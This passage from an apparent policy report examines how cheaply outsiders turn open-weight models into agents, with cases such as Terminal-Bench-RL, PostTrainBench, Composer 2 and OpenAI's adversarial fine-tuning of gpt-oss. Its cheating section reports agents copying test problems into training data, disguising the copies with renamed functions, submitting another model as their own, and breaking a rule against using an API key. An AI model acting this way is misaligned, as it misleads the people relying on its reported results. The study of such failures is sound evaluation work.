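The prices in earlier sections assume that the buyer knows how to use the processors to train a model. Most of the successful runs came from companies or university groups. If turning a tool into an agent takes a team like that, few people could do it even at SERA's prices. Accounts by people who worked alone give some idea of how far one person can get and what stops them.

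### People working alone

Dan Austin, a software engineer who publishes code as Danau5tin, set out to use reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B to do command-line work. According to Danau5tin's *Terminal-Bench-RL*, the project had nearly everything a training run needs, including 331 practice tasks, a separate sandbox for every attempt, and code that ran stably on anything from two A100 processors to 32 H100s. Test results determined 65% of the reward, and another model's assessment of how the agent had worked determined the rest.

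Austin ran out of money before the full training run could start. In a post announcing the project, Dan estimated that it would cost £30,000 to £50,000, or roughly $40,000 to $67,000. The longest run Austin paid for trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B for just over 60 steps, mainly to check that the code worked. The project's one benchmark result, 13.75% on Terminal-Bench, came from the untrained Qwen3-32B with good instructions and tools. This still beat a Stanford agent built on a Qwen3 model seven times the size.

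The estimate was two to three times what DeepSWE-Preview's final run cost, so more experience might have brought it down. Austin could not train an adapter instead because the training framework did not support adapters yet, and Austin had already moved the project twice because of bugs in other frameworks. Judging the agent's conduct was also a problem, because the best judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, passed only 47% of Austin's test cases and was too expensive for a long run.

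A second engineer, tsnewnami, finished a training run for about $90. The agent, described in *Training an Agent with Reinforcement Learning*, answers questions about a codebase by searching for functions and reading them, in at most ten turns. tsnewnami chose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct because it already answered half the questions correctly, while smaller versions answered fewer than a fifth. GPT-4.1 wrote about 2,300 training questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. After two days of training on one H100, the agent answered 86% of each batch correctly.

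That figure comes from the training questions. At 12 questions per step, the model went through the whole set in about 192 steps, so it was already repeating some of them by step 264, when it reached 86%. The score on new questions could be much lower. The task is also easy for an agent, with two read-only tools and no long chain of work. tsnewnami still had to deal with crashing model servers, dropped connections and a grading flaw that let the agent get credit for a wrong answer by repeating the names of relevant functions when the question included them.

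The blogger who trained adapters for Qwen3.6-27B spent much of the project dealing with software problems. According to *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency*, the first harness, OpenAI's Codex CLI, produced malformed tool calls, and the blogger got a baseline score only by repeating runs and combining the results. The usual program for running models was too unstable to record good trajectories, and some of the training data may have been damaged on export. The model's starting score was also low, because the blogger had compressed it to run on consumer hardware. It scored 42.7% in the Pi harness before training, whereas its developer reports 59.3% for the uncompressed model in the Terminus 2 harness. Part of that gap is due to the difference in harness, but none of the adapters closed it.

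Some long training runs are the work of one person. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops*, an independent project, trained Qwen3-14B for 495 steps to edit a script that trains a small language model. The reward was the script's measured performance. Students can start with even fewer resources, because a compressed 9-billion-parameter model fits on processors that Kaggle, a data science website, lends out free for about 30 hours a week. There is little published evidence of what students achieve this way.

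### The skills involved, and which ones are for sale

Post-training, which turns a base model into something more useful, takes more than programming. *AutoTrainess* lists planning, building datasets, running stable training jobs, evaluating the results and keeping track of everything over many hours. For agents, five skills matter most.

| Skill | What can go wrong | Help available by late 2026 |
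|---|---|---|
| Sandbox engineering | DeepSWE-Preview's 512 simultaneous sandboxes crashed the program managing them | Good |
| Reward design | An agent gets credit for repeating words from the question | Good where software can check the result, poor elsewhere |
| Keeping training stable | A software upgrade reversed Golubev and colleagues' gains until they found the cause | Fairly good, through tested default settings |
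| Memory for long contexts | tsnewnami's model server timed out when the agent read too much | Good, especially from hosted services |
| Evaluation | A model memorizes the test and its trainer takes this for skill | Tests are easy to run but hard to interpret |

Tinker, a hosted service from Thinking Machines Lab, handles most of the work of managing processors. The customer writes the training loop, and the service runs the model and updates an adapter on its own machines. Austin used it for a later project, as Danau5tin notes in *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)*. The customer still has to supply the tasks, the sandboxes and the reward.

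Other packages run on the user's own or rented machines. *ART* (Hilton, Corbitt and colleagues, 2025), the framework that tsnewnami used, manages both the model server and the adapter training. It alternates between collecting attempts and training on them for a set number of rounds. Microsoft's *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a framework of about 3,500 lines of code, would have spared Austin some of the work, because it connects an existing agent to reinforcement learning without requiring anyone to rebuild the agent.

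OpenRL is aimed at companies. *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* (Anthony, 2026) reports that Google previewed it in June 2026 and later donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. It gives a company a private training service on its own cluster, so researchers can work on the training loop while infrastructure engineers handle the scaling. Tinker is probably more useful to a novice, who has no infrastructure engineers. The difference also matters to regulators, because Tinker's operator could refuse to train a particular model, whereas nobody is in a position to refuse a job on a private cluster.

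Developers who use these packages must still decide what to reward the agent for, which remains hard when software can't check the result. A write-up by AI Engineer (2026) calls the research and operational details of training "still difficult".

Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, argues that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes. Lambert cites figures from Microsoft AI in which the median software engineering attempt lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns. This is compatible with the cheap runs described earlier, since mediocre agents are getting easier to make even as outsiders find it harder to match the best ones.

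### Agents that do the training themselves

A novice might not need these skills if an AI agent has them. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents a base model, a target benchmark, internet access, one H100 and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. The base models were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and the seven benchmarks covered mathematics, science, programming, function calls, creative writing and health advice.

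In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to complete Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a training script and filtered out examples that resembled the test. Training timed out after almost six hours, so the agent cut the data from 203,000 examples to 20,000. It then tracked down a missing configuration file and trained again on 30,000 examples. The final model solved 37.3% of the problems, up from zero. The run took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for Opus, plus up to $30 for the processor.

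The scores in the table are averages across all the base models and benchmarks, with more weight on benchmarks where official instruction training adds little. The GPT-5.5 score comes from version 1.1 of the benchmark. The DeepSeek score comes from a separate November 2026 test in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

| Who did the post-training | Score |
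|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5 |
| Nobody, but with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 |
| The models' own developers | 51.1 |

Much of the early progress was in formatting. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach a score of about 30 fairly easily by teaching base models to follow instructions and present answers properly, but thought that going much further would probably take imitation of stronger models or reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's 36.4 is therefore more interesting than any result in the original paper, although Gao and colleagues made the task easier by downloading useful datasets in advance. They also made it harder by using a less powerful processor.

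Agents that train models do best on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calls, compared with 67% for Google's instruction model. In results collected in *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol trained one of the four base models to score 93.5% on function calls, compared with 84.0% for the official model. On creative writing it reached only 13.6%, far below the official model's 49.2%, and its average was 36.5, below the official model's 44.8.

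A tool-like model may be bad at writing valid function calls, so this strength is relevant to certificates. But the benchmark tests only a single call, and none of the seven benchmarks tests whether the trained model can carry out a long task. The agents also start from base models, whereas a certified tool would already follow instructions. A version of the experiment that starts with an instruction-tuned model and ends with software repair would be easy to build. Based on Shen and colleagues' prices, training on 400 of their published trajectories would take about 11 hours on one H100, just over the current limit.

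### Cheating and what it means for a novice

Rank and colleagues had a language model check the agents' code for cheating, and it flagged 23 runs by five agents. Twelve of the flags came from the 84 runs by Opus 4.6, which had the best score. It copied test problems into its training data and in one case added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to see. Kimi K2.5 failed to train one model and submitted the developer's instruction model instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote in its reasoning that it was not allowed to generate data with an OpenAI key, then did so four and a half hours later, probably because the rule had dropped out of its context window.

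Flagged runs received the base model's score, so cheating the checker caught did not inflate the results, though the checker may have missed some. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the function-call test itself, which the hosting website labels as training data, so its 89% score on that test calls for some caution.

AI agents can take over a lot of the engineering, but someone still has to find out whether the resulting model works. An expert would check whether it had just memorized a benchmark. A novice might not know how, and could end up with a model that was useless for anything else.

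### Training the trainer

Gao and colleagues also trained open models to be better at post-training. They built 281 practice tasks from published datasets and had leading models attempt them. These models made some basic mistakes, such as training on tiny datasets without fixing the setting that tells a model when to stop writing, or trying one recipe after another without reading any of the failed answers. The researchers added guidance against such mistakes and kept 324 good sessions for training.

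Imitating those sessions raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on PostTrainBench from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above the 27.8 that GPT-5.5 scored in the same tests at medium reasoning effort. Gao and colleagues also used a shorter version of the benchmark, which measures how much of the gap to the official model an agent closes:

r = (trained score − base score) / (official score − base score)

If the base model scored 20%, the official model 80% and the agent's model 50%, r would be 0.5, because the agent closed half the gap between the base and official models. Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 as 1. On average, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B closed 6% of the gap before training and 53% after, with five hours per attempt. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash closed 63% without extra training. Both are open-weight models, so a novice could get this help even if every commercial provider refused.

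Agents can also choose the training method. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided when to rewrite the harness of another model, gpt-oss-120b, and when to train an adapter for it. That model had to write programs that sort Chinese criminal cases into 191 charges. Changes to the harness raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and training raised it to 70.1%. However, the paper describes scoring the training attempts on the test cases, so the 70.1% may not hold for new cases.

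Austin's later project, ai-trains-ai, used reinforcement learning to teach a model this kind of work. The trainer is an adapter for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description of a skill, it writes a complete reinforcement learning job, with practice tasks, a reward and settings. A model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters goes through that job once, and a hidden test scores it. *AI Trains AI* (2026), an analysis of the project, gives the trainer's own reward:

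reward = 0.35 × efficiency in writing a valid job + 0.60 × training result + 0.05 × speed

The trainer first learned to write fewer broken jobs. This alone could raise its score, because 40% of the reward does not depend on how good the small model becomes. Later the quality of the results improved too, from about 0.30 to 0.41. The trainer's clearest change in behavior was picking the larger of the two small models for 95% of its jobs, up from 42%. On a type of task left out of training, its average reward rose from 0.40 to 0.55 by step 34, then fell to 0.49 by step 54. Each average covers only ten attempts, so the rise could be partly luck.

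The project used about 1,750 training jobs on real processors. An earlier version had failed because one line in the code that checked whether a small model had used its tools looked for the tool's name in the wrong place. That part of the score, worth 0.4, was therefore always zero. The reward went up anyway, and a less experienced person might have published the rising curve, but Austin found the mistake, threw out the trained weights and started again.

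### What a trial with novices would look like

Most of these "amateurs" work in software. *AI Trains AI* identifies Austin as a principal software engineer at Microsoft, and tsnewnami evaluated customer support agents for work. Their accounts are good evidence of what one skilled engineer can do with spare time and a small budget, but only weak evidence of what anyone else could do.

Successes are also more likely to get written up. Someone who gives up after a week of server crashes has little to report, so the blogger's account of failed adapters is unusually valuable. Readers can also misinterpret results. Some commenters on Austin's first project praised the 13.75% as if training had produced it, until another reader pointed out that no trained model had been tested. On the other hand, people who train agents for business or crime have reasons to keep quiet about what worked. Two of the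 solo projects also used models and tools from 2025, so their results probably understate what the same people could do now.

A fair trial would recruit people who can write simple programs but have never trained a model. Each would get the same tool-like model, with perhaps $1,000 and a month to turn it into an agent. Half, chosen at random, would also get help from a leading AI agent, and a group of professional engineers would do the same work for comparison. The organizers would set the passing score in advance, test every submission on hidden tasks in several harnesses, and count anyone who dropped out as a failure. They would also record where people got stuck, because the next software release may fix a problem with sandboxes but may not help people choose a good reward.

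Even a trial in which everyone failed would leave a lot of room for doubt. If none of n participants succeeds, the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 30 participants, that is about 10%, and it takes about 300 to bring it down to 1%. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of turning a certified tool into an agent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Since one published success is enough, a regulator would learn more from the best few participants than from the typical one.

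## Agents that outsiders have built on open models

Outsiders have been releasing agents trained from open models since 2023. The record contains little about cost or skill, but it gives some idea of who converts models, which ones they choose and how soon they do it.

### From Llama to commercial coding agents

The earliest of these models could barely act. In May 2023 Shishir Patil and colleagues released Gorilla, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to turn a user's description of a job into a line of code that would call a suitable program. Gorilla didn't see the result or choose a next step, so it was still a tool. ToolLLaMA, released that July, could call an online service, read the reply and decide what to call next. In October the AgentTuning project released AgentLM, which it had trained on simulated shopping, household and database tasks.

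These are clear cases of further training turning a model into an agent, because the Llama models they started from had almost no agent training. The resulting agents were weak, however.

By 2025 outsiders were training models for more specialized work. ByteDance built UI-TARS on Alibaba's Qwen2-VL to look at a screen and control the mouse and keyboard. University researchers used reinforcement learning to make Search-R1, a set of Qwen2.5 and Llama models that alternate between reasoning and querying a search engine.

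Coding agents provide the best evidence from this period. When Together AI announced DeepSWE-Preview in July 2025, it listed four other open agents with 32 billion parameters: OpenHands-LM, SWE-agent-LM, R2EGym-Agent and Skywork-SWE. They scored between 34.4% and 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified. All four started from Qwen2.5-Coder, which solves about 7% of those tasks without further training. Four different groups got similar results from the same weights, which suggests that success didn't depend on one unusually skilled team.

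Most commercial agents of 2026 start from models that can already work as agents. Cursor's Composer 2 is the best known. Paper Instruments also improved an existing agent when it trained Ultramarine 1 Flash from GLM-5.3 Flash, and Hugging Face improved existing agents with its harness adapters.

| Agent | Trained by | Starting model | Already an agent? | Claimed result | Starting model's license |
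|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla (2023) | University researchers | LLaMA | No | Beat GPT-4 at writing software calls | Research only |
| ToolLLaMA (2023) | University researchers | Llama 2 | No | Similar to ChatGPT at using online services | Commercial use, with conditions |
| AgentLM (2023) | University researchers | Llama 2 | No | Largest version similar to GPT-3.5 on new agent tasks | Commercial use, with conditions |
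| SWE-agent-LM (2025) | Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Barely | 6.8% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified | Apache 2.0 (permissive) |
| DeepSWE-Preview (2025) | Together AI and Agentica | Qwen3-32B | A weak one | 23% to 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified | Apache 2.0 |
| Composer 2 (2026) | Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench | Modified MIT (permits commercial use) |

### How the origin of Composer 2 came out

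Cursor makes a popular code editor with built-in AI. It launched Composer 2 on March 19, 2026 as its own model, without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn found out within hours by sending Cursor's network traffic through a program that displays each request. One request contained the model name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning and "0317" for March 17, two days before the launch. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 too.

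The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who investigated the model themselves. Both accounts could be partly true, but VentureBeat's is more convincing because it includes the identifier and explains how Fynn got it.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the same day that Cursor had used Kimi K2.5, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may at first have failed to meet the license's attribution requirement, but Moonshot made no such complaint.

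Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named the starting model as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on their knowledge of code, their ability to keep track of a program's state and how well they predicted the text of Cursor's own codebase.

### What Cursor's training added

Cursor continued the model's original training on a large collection of text, mostly code. It then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on realistic coding tasks in the same harness that customers use. The table compares the two models. The middle column gives Kimi's scores in Cursor's tests, with Moonshot's own figures in parentheses.

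| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 |

The gain over Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual is 8.6 points using Cursor's measurement of Kimi and 0.7 points using Moonshot's. Cursor describes the two models as similar on that benchmark. The gain on Terminal-Bench is at least 10.9 points using either company's measurement.

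CursorBench shows the largest gain but is the hardest to interpret. Cursor built it from its own engineers' sessions and ran both models in the harness that Composer 2 had trained in, which put Kimi at a disadvantage. However, CursorBench's tasks are closer to the long jobs that a regulator would worry about. A typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public benchmarks.

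Cursor also reports that reinforcement learning raised both the average score and the share of tasks solved at least once in several attempts. This is some evidence, from a very large model, that training can enable an agent to solve new tasks as well as make it more reliable on those it could already solve.

Cursor modified the Kimi base substantially. According to VentureBeat, Robinson said that about a quarter of the total computing behind Composer 2 went into that base. If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much computing as Moonshot had. The Decoder reports the quarter as a share of pretraining only, which would leave the ratio for the whole project unknown. Either way, Composer 2 shows what a well-funded company can do with downloaded weights, but it is almost no evidence of what hobbyists can do.

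Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that this second product also started from Kimi K2.5 and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. It also says that Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, bought Cursor in August 2026.

### Counting the derivatives

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can tag it with the model they started from and say whether theirs is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantization (a compressed copy). Researchers use these tags to build family trees of models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) did this for 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

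Most of a model's descendants may involve no new training. IBM's Granite 3.1, an example from Laufer and colleagues, had 146 descendants. Of the 18 made directly from Granite, 13 were compressed copies and five were fine-tunes.

Counts therefore depend heavily on what qualifies as a derivative. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face counted 151,448 in its own report that month, quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba may have included other websites or counted more kinds of copies. Hugging Face also reported 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, or about 38,000 to 45,000 in the first seven months of 2026.

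Lambert and Brand (2026) use stricter rules in *The ATOM Report*. They count only derivatives that people have downloaded more than five times and whose parent is one of about 1,500 leading language models, and they leave out copies repackaged to run on personal computers. By their count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Even these rules let through a burst of spam in June 2024.

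None of these studies counts how many derivatives are meant for agent work. Hugging Face's task labels don't help much, since "text generation" covers both coding agents and chatbots that write poems. A researcher would have to read the model cards, the descriptions that uploaders write. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) collected 2,688 derivatives of small models, searched their cards for words about fine-tuning and safety, and had a language model judge the cards that remained. A researcher could do the same with words such as "agent" and "tool use", but this would count only what uploaders wrote. They would still have to run the models to find out which ones could act as agents.

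*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counts 177,436 software tools made for agents. Over 16 months, the share of usage going to tools that change something, rather than just read or analyze it, rose from 27% to 65%. That suggests people are giving agents more to do, but it doesn't show which models the agents run on.

### Why labels and downloads mislead

A model family tree built from tags is accurate only if the tags are. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, observe that most model descriptions don't give accurate information about parentage. Descriptions also get worse from parent to derivative. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated.

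Researchers can sometimes identify a missing parent from the models themselves. Horwitz and colleagues compare weights. *LLM DNA* (2025) compares how models behave, and found a close relationship between Microsoft's Orca 2 and the chatbot Vicuna that Hugging Face's records don't mention. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the higher probability that a model assigns to text it was trained on. Suppose model A was trained on one dataset, and somebody then trains it on a second to make model B. B should still assign the first dataset a higher probability than an unrelated model would, but A should not do the same for the second, and this difference identifies A as the parent.

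License labels are unreliable too. Laufer and colleagues found that the license changed in 15% of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. The change was usually from a restrictive license to a permissive one, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. A developer whose license forbade training a certified tool into an agent could expect some uploaders to drop that condition.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including those from automated tests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OPT-125M, a small, old model that a popular program fetches every time the program's developers test it. A company that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of employees counts as a single download.

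To correct for this, Longpre and colleagues count each user at most once a day and drop models with fewer than 200 downloads. For some analyses, they also ignore downloads of models more than a year old. The 200-download rule removes about a million of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads. That is sensible for measuring popularity but poorly suited to certification, because even an agent with 50 downloads is enough to disprove a reach certificate.

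### How soon the agents appear

Release dates give an upper limit on how long outsiders needed to build the first agent from a model, because someone may have published an earlier agent that attracted less attention.

- **Llama 2 to AgentLM:** July to October 2023, about three months.
- **Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to SWE-Gym's agent:** November 12 to December 30, 2024, about seven weeks.
- **Qwen3-32B to DeepSWE-Preview:** late April to July 2, 2025, about nine weeks.
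- **Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2:** about eight weeks, based on the model's age at launch as given by the investor Tunguz.

SkyRL-Agent, trained from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, appeared even sooner, since Together AI included it in its comparison for DeepSWE-Preview. DeepSWE-Preview's final training run took six days, much less than the two-month delay.

SWE-Gym's agent is the most useful of these cases for judging certificates because its starting model was close to being a tool. A certificate issued at release, with a threshold of 10% on SWE-bench Verified, would have been out of date in seven weeks, long before an annual review.

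### What the public record misses

Composer 2 does not appear in any Hugging Face family tree, because Cursor never published its weights. The public learned of its origin only because Cursor left an identifier exposed. A company that trains an agent for internal use, or a criminal group that trains one for fraud, has even less reason to reveal it. The public count of agent derivatives is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how far it falls below the true number.

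Composer 2 also started from a model that could already act, so it is weak evidence about turning a tool into an agent. The cases from 2023 and 2024 are better evidence, but the people behind them had weaker teacher models, few ready-made environments and almost no published trajectories. If developers went back to releasing passive models to get them certified, outsiders would probably convert them faster than they converted Llama 2.

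## Testing a model under an assumed fine-tuning budget

The public record shows conversions only after they have happened. An official who has to decide before a model is released could try to convert it by training it as an outsider might, within a set budget, and then testing the result.

Testing only the released version of a model can greatly underestimate what it can do after fine-tuning. On one set of long questions about biological threats, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and to search the web, it scored above the company's estimate for human experts. A model may also score poorly as an agent because it writes malformed commands that a little training would fix.

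### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the first large test of this kind in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed that whoever modified the model couldn't build one like it from scratch but had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for processors. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning software, which is probably better than what most outsiders have.

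One part of the training rewarded the model for complying with requests it would normally refuse, and the other aimed to raise its ability in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the model learned to use a web browser while it reasoned. For cybersecurity, it practiced at a command line on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver finds a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. The researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

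The researchers then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a leading closed model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. If the fine-tuned model was no more capable than o3, it was presumably below High too.

| Area | Against the original gpt-oss | Against o3 | Against other open models |
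|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Much better on many tests | Worse on all but one of OpenAI's tests, similar on outside ones | Usually slightly ahead |
| Cybersecurity | Slightly better, within the margin of error | Worse | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and adding the browser. These changes didn't help with cybersecurity, where the original model never refused and the trained one didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Neither imitating a stronger internal model's successes nor choosing the best of several proposed actions at each step helped much. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them at least once.

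OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

### What the reviewers questioned

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method. They made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11. One reviewer, the evaluation organization METR, worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days.

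One major concern that METR (2025) reported as unresolved was that OpenAI hadn't published its thresholds for High capability in biology or shared them with METR. OpenAI said it had set them internally before the tests, but because they are unpublished, outsiders can't tell how close the fine-tuned model came to them. An authority that certifies models as tools would have to publish its threshold before testing.

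It is also unclear how much of the assumed seven-figure budget the experiments used, because the model card leaves cost estimates for later work. METR notes that the study excluded modifiers with greater resources, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the new weights for others to build on. That exclusion would be a serious flaw in a test for agency, because companies such as Together AI already publish agents trained from other companies' models.

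Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the worst case for other open models, because they fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer direction for an error. They also acknowledge that when each release is compared with the last one, a series of slightly more capable models could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

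The study is weak evidence about agency. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, partly because they thought a little more training was unlikely to raise the necessary agentic abilities by much. That was reasonable for gpt-oss, which had already had extensive agent training. The cybersecurity results are consistent with this, since many of the failures were general ones, such as misjudging time limits, writing malformed tool calls and giving up too early. But a model without that training can improve much more. Imitation training alone raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score on SWE-bench Verified from about 6% to 58%.

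### Tests since then

In March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Developers may now be taking up the idea. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. The document is some evidence of this shift because Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, wrote it with the safety organization Concordia AI. It also describes how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to selected security partners for testing, then to a broader group, and finally as open weights. It is unclear from the description whether anyone fine-tuned the model during those tests.

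Government institutes have also tested Kimi K3. In July 2026, before Moonshot AI released the model's weights, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it never ran arbitrary code, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. These scores appear to be for the model as Moonshot supplied it, and the institutes ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted.

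Training a model before testing it requires much deeper access. Tse and colleagues say that auditors of open-weight models need the weights themselves and the model's internal states. A law that required testing under an assumed fine-tuning budget would therefore have to give evaluators the weights, or at least a way to train them, before their public release.

### Choosing the modifier

A test could keep OpenAI's design but measure agency instead. The evaluator would first decide what kind of modifier to imitate. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that evaluators should write this down before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Otherwise they could choose a budget after seeing which one gives a convenient result. Zhang lists six things to specify: technical skill, knowledge of the field,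 organization, infrastructure, money and time.

Testers could take their budgets from the four kinds of modifier that Tse and colleagues describe. The last column of the table lists ways each kind might try to turn a model into an agent.

| Modifier | Resources | Possible route to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Existing software, no changes to the weights | Run the model in several harnesses |
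| Skilled developer | One machine and public fine-tuning tools | Train an adapter on published trajectories |
| Professional team | Full fine-tuning and agent engineering | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
| Well-resourced actor | Money, data and skill comparable to a model developer's | New environments and long reinforcement learning runs |

The budget in the second row would be too low even if most people who download models are hobbyists, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, ordinary users can run what a professional team has published. The third row is therefore probably the lowest sensible choice, and Cursor's Composer 2 suggests that the fourth is realistic for popular models.

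### Choosing the threshold

The threshold could be a score on a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, but that says little about how long a task the agent can handle. METR's time horizon measures this directly. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that an agent completes half the time. METR estimates how long people need for each task, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against length. A simple version of the curve is:

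P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, H is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is one hour and β is 1, the agent completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

A reach certificate could then state that nobody can, within the budget, turn these weights into an agent with a time horizon of four hours or more. The authority would still have to decide what "reliably" means. If it means an 80% success rate, the agent in the example can reliably do only 15-minute tasks. But someone who can check the results and try again may accept a 20% success rate, and could use the same agent to complete many four-hour tasks.

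Time horizons have their own weaknesses. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so a model converted into a financial agent might score poorly. High estimates are uncertain because long tasks are few and expensive to time. A modifier's training data might also resemble the test tasks, which would inflate the result. An evaluator would need hidden tasks from several fields and would have to test each agent in the harness it trained in and a few others.

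### Spending the budget

Suppose the budget is $100,000 and the model has about 32 billion parameters. At the prices reported earlier, ten imitation runs on published trajectories would cost about $14,000, and three reinforcement learning runs the size of DeepSWE-Preview's would cost about $58,000. That leaves about $28,000 for new tasks and for finding good settings. The same budget would pay for far fewer runs on a model with a trillion parameters.

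Before fine-tuning a model, an evaluator should run it in several harnesses with its thinking turned on, and try merging in the agent training of any closely related model, because these methods cost less. Research on modified models has focused mostly on fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues list merging, pruning, compression and other changes that can also undo a model's safety training. They note that researchers rarely study these changes under adversarial conditions.

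The main result would be the score of the best agent from any of these attempts. That agent needs a second test, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If ten agents are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the top score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Testing the top agent again on new tasks removes this bias.

An evaluator should also report the score at several levels of spending. If the score stopped rising after $20,000, it probably wouldn't matter if an outsider spent a little more than the assumed budget. If it was still rising at $100,000, the certificate would depend heavily on the budget the authority chose.

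### What the modifier already has

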